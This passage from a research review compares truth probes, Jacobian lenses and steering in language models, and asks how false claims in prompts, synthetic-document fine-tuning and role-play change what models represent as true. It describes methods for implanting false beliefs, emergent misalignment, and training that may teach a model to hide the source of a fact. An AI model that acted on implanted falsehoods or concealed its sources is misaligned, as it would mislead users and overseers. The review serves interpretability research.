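Schouten and colleagues compared the face-value and own-view errors at each layer of the two OLMo models, using probes trained only on science hypotheses. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned model leaned more towards own-view errors, so its probes depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

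Alice's opinion, by contrast, had less influence on label-free probes in the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since an assistant might learn to accept what its prompt states as fact but discount an opinion attributed to a third party. But each result comes from a single instruction-tuned model, so the effect of instruction tuning on truth probes is still an open question.

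### Moving a premise along the truth direction

A probe could detect a by-product of the model's reasoning that the model never uses. To test for this, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B and measured the probe's output for the hypothesis that followed. In layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it, they moved each activation along a probe's direction by the distance between the average true and average false activations.

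Moving affirmed premises towards "false" lowered the output for supported hypotheses and raised it for contradicted ones. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses. Directions from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from class means or contrast-consistent reflection, which is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's results.

In the France example, this would mean pushing the sentence "London is the capital of France" towards "false" and seeing the probe's output fall for "The capital of France is on the Thames". The direction seems to play a part in how the model draws conclusions from a premise, because if the added vector had merely carried over into later tokens, supported and contradicted hypotheses would have moved the same way. It is probably not the whole mechanism, since denying the premises in words lowered the average output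 for supported hypotheses by 23 to 28 points in the same model, more than twice as much as adding the vector did. The experiment measured only the probe's output, and the model's answer might have changed less, or not at all.

### From bare facts to passages and summaries

Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe trained entirely on bare facts would work on text that comes with a document. They trained four kinds of probe on statements such as "The salmon is a fish", using Llama-3.1-8B, and applied them to three tasks:

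- SciQ consists of science questions with supporting texts. The researchers took 1,000 questions and paired each with its correct option and a wrong one.
- BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. The researchers reversed some of the answers to balance right and wrong ones.
- XSum consists of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The researchers used 998 examples, half of them with summaries that annotators had marked as containing hallucinations.

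They report that the probes generalised to all three tasks, and that most became more accurate when the prompt included answer options or worked examples. But passages like those in the first two tasks rarely contradict common knowledge. Suppose the model's memory agrees with the passage on 90 of 100 questions. A probe that tracked memory perfectly would then score 90 per cent, and so would a probe that tracked the passage but made ordinary errors on ten questions.

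The news summaries are more informative. In one, the golfer Rory McIlroy is within a shot of the joint leaders after the third round of a tournament. A model is unlikely to remember many details like this, so a probe that ignored the article should do badly. If the probes' success on XSum is genuine, the direction that separates true from false statements presented on their own also responds to facts that only the document supplies. However, the true summaries came from the original dataset, while the false ones came from a collection written mostly by older summarisation systems, so a probe might partly be responding to how well the summaries are written.

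Bao and colleagues did include false information in some prompts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they put five worked examples before each question and gave wrong answers in the last three. The probes did almost exactly as well as when all five were correct. But the wrong answers were to other questions, so, like the absurd prefixes that Burns and colleagues used, they did not provide an alternative to the answer being judged.

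### How a passage turns and stretches the truth direction

*How Context Shapes Truth* does use passages that contradict the answer, but it measures something different. It gives a model a statement and tells it to write a completion that either supports or refutes the statement, with or without a passage in the prompt. That makes four prompts per statement. For each one, it takes the activation at the last token before the model starts to write. The truth vector of a statement is the activation for the true completion minus the activation for the false one:

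v = a(true) − a(false)

Each statement has one such vector without the passage, v(nc), and one with it, v(c). The paper compares their directions and their lengths:

θ = arccos[ v(c) · v(nc) / (‖v(c)‖ ‖v(nc)‖) ]

relative magnitude = ‖v(c)‖² / ‖v(nc)‖²

For example, if v(nc) is (1, 0) and v(c) is (1, 1), the passage has turned the vector by 45 degrees. The relative magnitude is 2, but the vector is only about 41 per cent longer, because the formula squares the lengths.

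Four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern across their layers. In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. This may not mean much, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The angle then fell sharply to a minimum around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that, it stayed level for most datasets, but in three of the four models it rose again for a set of political fact-checks and for the ConflictQA passages that contradict the model's memory.

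ConflictQA also has a set of passages that match the memory answer. The table compares the two sets at each model's final layer. The angles are differences from a control, a random Wikipedia passage of the same length, so a positive number means the relevant passage turned the vector further than the control did.

| Model | Extra angle, opposing passages | Extra angle, matching passages | Relative magnitude, opposing | Relative magnitude, matching |
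|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1° | −7.0° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.2° | 4.9° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5° | −7.9° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.9° | 1.7° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

Opposing passages turned the vector further than matching ones in all four models, though the difference was small in SmolLM3-3B. The relative magnitudes didn't differ consistently. The paper suggests that operators of search-based systems could use a large angle in the later layers as a warning that a document conflicts with the model's memory. This seems reasonable, since a warning doesn't have to identify which of the two is right.

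### What "true" meant in that comparison

The label "true" came from the dataset's official answers, so it was a world label and didn't always agree with the memory answer. The passages were built around answers that GPT-4 gave without a document, and Xie and colleagues report that 22.7 per cent of GPT-4's answers on this set of questions were wrong. The "opposing" passage was therefore probably the correct one in roughly a fifth of cases, and a probe trained on the opposing passages with these labels could get nearly 80 per cent accuracy by always rejecting the passage. The paper also acknowledges that some opposing passages may not have contradicted anything the four much smaller models remembered, because the memory answers came from GPT-4.

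More surprisingly, the choice of label has no effect on either measure. Let s be +1 if supporting a statement is the true completion and −1 if refuting it is. Then

v = s × [a(support) − a(refute)]

with the same s whether or not there is a passage. In the formula for θ, the two factors of s multiply to 1, and in the relative magnitude they disappear when squared. The results would be identical if the experimenter had used the passage's answer as the label for both vectors, or had labelled the statements by tossing a coin. What the measures capture is how a passage changes the difference between a model that is about to support a statement and one that is about to refute it, having been told which to do. That difference may include something about truth, but it must also include the instruction.

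The results also have a selection effect, because the paper keeps only the statements for which a model followed the instruction in all four prompts. Llama-3.1-8B followed the instruction 51 per cent of the time with opposing passages and 41 per cent with matching ones, so the two averages probably come from partly different statements.

A separate experiment in the paper does depend on the labels. It averages over many statements to get a single direction, then adds that direction to the activations while the model writes. At the best layer and strength, this switched every test answer in three of the models when the prompt included a passage. Without a passage, it switched at least 98 per cent of them, except on one dataset where it switched 71 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, it switched every answer that followed a matching passage but only 11 per cent of those that followed an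 opposing one. The experimenters fitted a separate direction for each condition, so they didn't test whether a direction found without passages would push the model towards the passage answer or the memory answer.

### Which design can separate passage from memory

An experiment can distinguish a probe that tracks the passage from one that tracks the model's memory only if it keeps the probe fixed, contradicts something the model knows, and offers a rival answer. No dataset in these three studies meets all these conditions.

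| Data | Same probe with and without the text? | Does the text contradict the model's memory? | Does the text support a rival answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, denied premises | Yes | Usually | No |
| SNLI | Yes | No, there is no memory | No |
| SciQ, BoolQ and XSum | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| ConflictQA, opposing passages | No | Usually, for GPT-4 | Yes |

The denied premises in EntailmentBank come closest to testing this. Changing one word in the prompt moved the outputs of probes trained on bare hypotheses in the direction the prompt implied, so these probes don't purely track memory. The results can't show whether a probe would follow the prompt to a wrong answer, because the prompt never supports one.

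An experimenter could fill the gap by combining the designs. This would mean training a probe on bare statements, as Bao and colleagues did, asking the same model each ConflictQA question without a document, and then applying the probe unchanged to the ConflictQA passages. Questions with several possible answers would suit this better than the yes-or-no questions in *How Context Shapes Truth*, because they allow a third candidate answer. After the passage about Néma, a probe influenced by both passage and memory might score both Néma and Paris above Rome, and the difference between the Néma and Paris scores would show which source had more influence.

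## Going along with a text versus believing it

A model that answers "London" after the London passage may have changed its belief, or it may only be going along with the text. Experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In some, a truth direction reverses after a few turns of strange conversation. In others, the activations mark a claim as false even though the prompt presents it as a fact.

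### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "yes" as the correct answer, and trained a logistic regression probe on general questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they inserted each possible reply in turn, as if the model had given it, and took the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could score even the reply the model would not have given.

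They summarise the scores as a margin. Let φ be the probe's output before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, that is, w · h + b. Then, summing over all the questions q in a set,

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores 4 and the wrong one −3, the question adds 7 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe scores wrong answers higher than correct ones overall.

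The first test used a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the Earth is much larger than the sun. After the script, the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The probe, trained without the script, also reversed. Its margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethical judgments reversed as well.

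Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was tracking which answer the model should give, which in ordinary conversation is the true one. They therefore retrained it on general questions asked both with and without the script, much as Jayabahu had trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. The resulting direction separated true from false answers in both settings, so the probe could still identify the correct answers on opposite day, when the model was getting nearly every question wrong.

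The researchers then used the retrained probe on longer scripted conversations. In one, the assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how accurately the model itself answered questions after each conversation.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
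| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe showed a similar pattern. Its margin for general facts held up in both conversations, but its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Training on opposite day had not made the probe robust to every kind of context. The consciousness result depends on a debatable label, since the researchers counted the model's denial of conscious experiences as factual. The chakras result is less open to that objection.

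The researchers replayed these conversations from scripts that Gemma had not written, but they got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. Adding one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the assistant criticises its earlier replies, moved the margin much of the way back, though it stayed negative.

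Stories had a much weaker effect. When the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the role the model is playing, and that it changes less when the pretence is explicit. If so, a false encyclopedia paragraph should have more effect than a novel, because nothing marks it as fiction. But they didn't test documents, and the false claims in their conversations came from the assistant, not from a text the user had supplied.

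The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one. The 4-billion model showed little change, perhaps because it was worse at using the conversation.

CCS did worse than the trained probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran it a hundred times and kept the seventy runs that classified at least 90 per cent of held-out general facts correctly with no conversation in the prompt. After the conversations, most of these probes scored near or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic. Many scored below chance even on general facts, which the trained probe still classified correctly. An experimenter who set the sign of a CCS probe using ordinary questions could therefore find it reversed later in the same conversation.

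A final experiment changed the model's activations just before it answered. With an empty prompt, pushing them along a direction associated with "yes" made the model say yes more often. The same push had this effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model say no more often. The "yes" direction came from a different position in the text than the factuality direction, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction when it answers.

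### Why false text might lead to more false text

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that truth directions exist because false statements tend to appear near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It could also explain why false statements in a prompt affect later answers.

Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2 per cent of the events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event took place according to the article, so a true sentence such as "The talks did not take place" can contain an event marked as false.

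The toy model makes the argument precise. Each training text has two subjects, x and x′, each followed by an answer, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". A hidden bit T determines whether the text is truthful. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both answers are correct. Otherwise T is 0 and both answers are picked at random from a set A. A network that has memorised the facts but ignores T can only give the correct second answer the probability

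P(correct) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|

If half the texts are truthful and there are 100 possible answers, this is 0.505 every time. A network that keeps track of T can predict better. After "France, Paris" it can put almost all the probability on Rome, and after "France, London" it can spread the probability over all 100 answers. When the set of answers is very large, the average reduction in loss approaches the entropy of T, which is 1 bit per text if half the texts are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. In the experiments, even the 0.08-bit reduction was enough for a truth direction to form.

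The network computes T by comparing the text with what it has memorised. It adds the memorised answer for France and subtracts the answer in the text. If both are Paris, they cancel and leave a short vector, but if the text gives London, both terms remain and the vector is longer. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges the memorised answer for Italy when the rest of the vector is short and shrinks it when the rest is long. As a result, the network gives Rome a higher probability after a true statement than after a false one. So in the toy model, detecting that a statement is false makes the later answers worse.

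Ravfogel and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the correct ending of the next one was about 4.6 times less likely than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements at layer 11, multiplied it by three, and added it at every token. This tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false statements. So at least some of the lost accuracy was recoverable, as we would expect if the model still had the facts. They doubt that real models use the same mechanism as the toy one.

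The hypothesis explains only part of what happened in Gemma. If Gemma used a single bit for the whole text, it should also have become less accurate on general facts, but it still got 95 per cent of them right after both conversations. The toy network becomes uncertain after a false statement, whereas Gemma's probe scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones. A model that tracked what a particular speaker would say on a particular topic would fit these results better, but the toy model has neither speakers nor topics.

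### Counting words that mean "false"

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth direction. The lens translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it would push the model towards saying. For each layer, they fitted a matrix that approximates how a change in that layer's activation affects the final layer's activation. They multiplied the activation by this matrix, passed the result through the model's output step, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. This count, from 0 to 10, is the score.

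Sutradhar and Roger tested Qwen3-8B with a one-sentence fact inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They compared the original model with two kinds of trained model. They made the first kind by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they generated 10,000 documents that treat it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained a separate copy of the model on them. The second kind was a single model trained on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They hoped this model would learn to treat anything in the tag as knowledge. The table gives the average score at the end of the tag, before the model starts to answer.

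| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about this fact | 0.006 | – |
| Trained on documents about a different fact | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to accept the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model represented something like "wrong" after reading a false fact and almost never after a true one. A model trained on documents about one of the false facts did not do this for that fact, although it still reacted to other false facts. Lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave the same result, which suggests that the change wasn't just the original lens failing on the trained models' activations.

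This is good evidence that an unmodified model can detect a false claim in its prompt, but weaker evidence that the model still represents the claim as false while going along with it. In one test, the original model acted on the false fact in only 30 per cent of its responses, and in most of those it named the prompt as its source. The average score combines facts it went along with and facts it rejected. Sutradhar and Roger also measured the score over the course of an answer. Because the original model often didn't give the false answer, they had it read answers written by the model trained on the tag, so the score may reflect its reaction to that model's mistakes.

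Sutradhar and Roger's "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. They say "believes" means only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact.

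They give several reasons for caution. The facts in the main test came from the same generator as the training facts. Some models were also trained further with a reward for using the fact without naming its source, which may have taught them not to mention the tag without changing what they believed. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time, so it was mostly following the tag.

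Training also made the models less sceptical in general. When false statements appeared in the system prompt without a tag, the score was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the models trained on the tag. Models trained on documents about a single fact rated made-up things, such as a mineral called orrenite, 34 per cent likely to be real, compared with 1 per cent for the original. The trained models' low score may therefore partly reflect a weaker reaction to falsehoods of any kind.

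### Told in the prompt or trained into the weights

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared prompting and training as ways of giving a model a false fact. The study used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, ranging from the plausible (a golfer turned down a contract) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For prompting, the researchers had another model write 20 system prompts that argued for the fact as convincingly as possible, and kept the most effective one. For training, they used about 40,000 synthetic documents per fact.

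Both versions used most of the false facts in practical tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when writing code for an oven. But when a system prompt warned the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted version mostly went back to the truth, while the trained version mostly kept using the false facts, except for some of the most absurd ones. The trained version also held its position better in a four-turn debate with a second model.

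This suggests that the prompted model was only going along with the fact. Without the warning, though, a standard truth probe didn't show a difference. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on statements that sorted real people, places and things into categories, then applied it to multiple-choice questions at the last token of the assistant's answer. With both prompting and training, the probe generally scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most absurd facts. The warning lowered the probe's scores more for prompted facts than for trained ones.

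They then asked whether any direction could separate the false facts from real knowledge. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained probes on labelled data from 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the false facts as false. The exceptions were the most plausible facts implanted by training, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

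A direction that separates false facts from true ones doesn't have to represent disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal or conventional something was. It also responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is closer to what we would expect if the model were merely going along with the facts.

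### Speaking as Darwin

A role can imply false claims without stating them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves," and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They rescaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

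Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98 per cent of the time. But the scores of false beliefs from the character's era rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that people of the time also accepted. When the researchers inserted one of these false beliefs as the model's own statement and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true claims. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character.

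System prompts had a similarly limited effect. They raised the scores of the false beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods for all 15 characters, but those scores stayed on the false side.

Some kinds of training had larger effects. A longer procedure for instilling a character made the model defend false beliefs from the character's era 62 per cent of the time, and raised those beliefs' scores by 0.20 relative to the matched falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In those models, the scores of statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The small shifts in ordinary role-play therefore weren't due to the probe being unable to detect larger ones.

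Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They trained it on plain text, and on statements in a chat format it did no better than chance in some of Llama's middle layers, though it worked well at layer 56, where they took their main measurements.

### How the results can all hold

The table compares how the four studies tested false claims in models that had not been trained to believe them.

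| Study | What the prompt contained | Where the activations came from | Measure | Result for false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | A conversation in which the assistant makes the claims | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | Truth probe | Scored as true |
| Slocum and colleagues | A system prompt arguing for the claim | End of the assistant's answer | Truth probe | Mostly scored as true |
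| Sturgeon and colleagues | A description of a character | End of a statement in the user's message | Truth probe | Scored as false |
| Sutradhar and Roger | The claim in one sentence | End of the system prompt | Count of words like "false" | Marked as false |

The measures can disagree even on the same activation. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction records whether a statement fits the conversation and a perpendicular one records whether it matches memory. On ordinary facts the two agree, so true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A class-means probe trained on such facts weights both directions equally. If "London" lies at (3, −1) after a persuasive passage, the probe adds the two numbers, gets 2, and scores it as true. A measure that uses only the second direction gets −1 and scores it as false. Opposite day was a real example of such disagreement, since one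 probe reversed while another, trained on examples from both settings, still separated true from false.

Position probably matters too. At the end of a system prompt, the model has just read a claim and hasn't yet had to respond to it, whereas at the word "Yes" in the assistant's reply, the prompt already contains an answer in the assistant's voice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they moved their statements into the assistant's turn.

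The content of the prompts more likely explains why their results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues. A prompt that describes Darwin's era and way of speaking doesn't mention the aether, whereas the prompts in the other study contained arguments for the claim that the probe then scored. A single bare sentence in a tag is also less persuasive than the best of 20 arguments. Some of the disagreement may also be due to model size, if larger models adapt more to context, as they did in the Gemma experiments. The clearest internal "false" came from a model with 8 billion parameters, while the clearest reversals came from models with 27 and 70 billion.

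A reversed probe score can still matter for what the model does next. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that models contradicted when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give her correct birthplace when asked for it. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted at most 26 per cent of such answers. A truth probe applied just after the answer was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer. Pushing the activations towards "false" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, while pushing them towards "true" made them retract almost none.

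Yang and Jia call what the probe measures a momentary belief. It affects what the model says next, while the stored fact remains available to a separate question. If the same is true of knowledge conflicts, a probe that scores London higher may be reading a state that guides the model's answer, even though the model still has the fact about Paris. Besides asking related questions, an experimenter could test whether the model believes the passage by adding a warning to the prompt and measuring again. If Paris then scores higher, the model was probably only going along with the passage. It could instead have changed its mind twice, but that seems less likely because facts trained into the weights mostly survived the same kind of warning.

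## Fact popularity and model confidence

A passage that names London as the capital of France contradicts a fact that appears countless times in a model's training data. The same conflict dataset could include a passage with the wrong year for the census that counted 35 people in Lukhi, a village in Iran. That passage contradicts almost nothing the model has learned, because the right year may appear in the training data once or never. The closed-book check removes questions the model can't answer, but some of the memories that pass it are much firmer than others.

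### Measuring the strength of a memory

The easiest way to estimate whether a model knows a fact is to measure the fact's popularity. Researchers count the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject and assume that subjects people look up often also appeared often in the training text. When that text is public, they can count how often the subject and the answer appear near each other. Either count is the same for every model trained on similar text, so it can't show what a particular model retained.

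A more direct measure is the probability that the model gives its memory answer when there is no passage. However, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which makes it look less certain than it is. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. If group i has a share pᵢ of the probability, then

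semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If the model puts 90 per cent on Paris and 10 per cent on Lyon, the entropy is 0.33. If it spreads its probability evenly over five cities, the entropy is 1.61.

None of these measures shows whether the memory is correct. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports that Llama 3 gave its unaided answers to questions about recent news an average probability of 0.61, but only 7 per cent of them were right.

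### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define one score for a passage and another for a question. The persuasion score of a passage c for a question q compares the model's answers after that passage with its average answers over all the passages in the experiment:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

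The sum runs over all possible answers a. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score of the passages, weighted by how likely each passage is:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally likely passages for each question, one naming the right answer and one naming a wrong answer.

| Question | Passage names | P(right answer) | P(wrong answer) | Persuasion |
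|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | London | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Capital of France | Paris | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.11 |
| Year of the Lukhi census | the wrong year | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Year of the Lukhi census | the right year | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

For the France question, the model's probabilities averaged over the two passages are 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. The London passage therefore scores 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. The France question's susceptibility is about 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the census question.

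The Paris passage agrees with the model's memory but gets a higher persuasion score than the London one, because the baseline p(a | q) is the average over passages, not the closed-book answer. The scores measure how much the answer depends on which passage the model reads, not how often a false passage overrides the model's memory.

Du and colleagues computed susceptibility scores for Pythia models using 122 kinds of question, each asked about 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when phrased as open questions, and for 61 when phrased as yes-or-no questions. The correlation between susceptibility and how often an entity and its answer appeared together in the training text was only −0.23, but the highest scores fell more clearly as this frequency rose. Familiar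 entities were rarely very susceptible, while unfamiliar ones sometimes were and sometimes weren't.

### Famous subjects and famous substitutes

PopQA, the source of many of the conflict items described earlier, comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). It has about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from very popular to very obscure. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects, but hardly any better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo got 15 per cent right with 6 billion parameters and 16 per cent with 20 billion, and a version of GPT-3 got 19 per cent.

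Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Models often gave the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" for a colour, or guessed a country from the sound of a name. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and had little or no relationship with popularity. A correct closed-book answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

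Jin and colleagues gave models PopQA questions with passages that contradicted the models' memory. As expected, the models mostly relied on the passage for obscure subjects and relied more on memory as popularity rose.

The substitute's popularity can also matter. Longpre and colleagues sorted people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views. For each passage whose answer was a person, they made five versions, replacing the answer with a name from each group. For questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training data of their T5 model, the model gave the new name more often the more popular it was. With obscure names, it more often gave the original answer or something else. The substitute's popularity was much less predictive for other questions.

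An earlier study of capital cities seems to have found the opposite. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), models in that study were more likely to give the memory answer when the false city was a frequent one. The two experiments used different models and passages, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Either way, experiments that compare famous and obscure facts should use substitutes of about equal popularity.

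### Confident answers and implausible edits

ClashEval tests both the model's confidence and how far the edited answer is from the truth. It has 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and news, each with the document that answers it. Wu and colleagues edited the answers to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly (Bob Green to Rob Greene), significantly (Bilgorn Grevalle) or comically (Blob Lawnface).

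When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer 60.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 31.3 per cent. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90 per cent of the time, so Claude Opus's lower rate in the first case wasn't because it ignored documents in general.

The more probability a model assigned to the answer it gave without the document, the less often it switched to the document's answer. Across subjects and models, each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document. That slope is fairly shallow, since even a 4.5-point fall per step would lower the rate by only 45 points between no confidence and complete confidence.

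Models also followed documents less often when the edit was more extreme. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect with a cruder edit. When they replaced a date or a number with a name on questions similar to the training data, their model gave the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time. A model can therefore reject a false passage because it is confident in its own answer or because the passage's claim is implausible, and experimenters have to vary the two separately.

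Confidence also helps predict which source is right. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the document, ranked its confidence within each condition, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent on questions where at least one source was right. However, GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5 per cent of cases, up from 2.1.

### Facts that change

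*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models adopted a passage's answer less often for changeable facts, such as who holds an office, than for stable ones, although one might expect the several answers in their training data to make them easier to sway. The study measured how changeable a fact is by the number of times people had edited it in Wikidata, and gave three 7-billion-parameter models both original and altered passages. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78 per cent of cases for facts with no edits and in 61 per cent for changeable ones. The other two models showed similar gaps.

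Among the changeable facts, a version of the persuasion score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits, 0.10 with the subject's popularity, and 0.003 with semantic entropy. The correlation with popularity is weak and in the unexpected direction. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture published in 2026, Augenstein (2025) calls changeability the strongest and most consistent negative indicator of persuasion, ahead of popularity. Augenstein also warns that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject a passage, and that knowledge conflicts are rare in the documents search systems retrieve.

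The lecture isn't independent support, because Augenstein co-wrote the *DYNAMICQA* paper. There are also reasons to doubt that the result is about firm memories. Without a passage, the models got only 7 to 13 per cent of the questions right. Llama-2 switched to the passage answer 17 points less often on changeable facts, but it kept its earlier answer only 3 points more often. In most of the remaining cases it presumably gave some third answer, so the passages about changeable facts may have been harder to read.

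The near-zero correlation with semantic entropy is also little evidence that uncertainty doesn't matter. With ten sampled answers, entropy can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, but Marjanović and colleagues report averages between 10 and 19. Their formula doesn't rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1, so the score probably depends heavily on how long the answers are.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested edits and popularity together on 450 PopQA questions and found the opposite ranking: popularity predicted whether models resisted a false sentence, but the number of edits did not. Its measure of edits was coarser, since it counted changes to everything about the subject rather than only to the fact in question. PopQA also consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film. Popularity may matter more for stable facts, and changeability may matter more for facts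 like who is prime minister, but nobody has shown this on a single dataset with a good measure of both.

Studies also disagree about wrong memories. As described earlier, Jin and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Llama 4 Maverick did the reverse. When reminded of its earlier answer, it switched to the false answer on 83 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and 57 per cent of those it had got right.

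### Newer models

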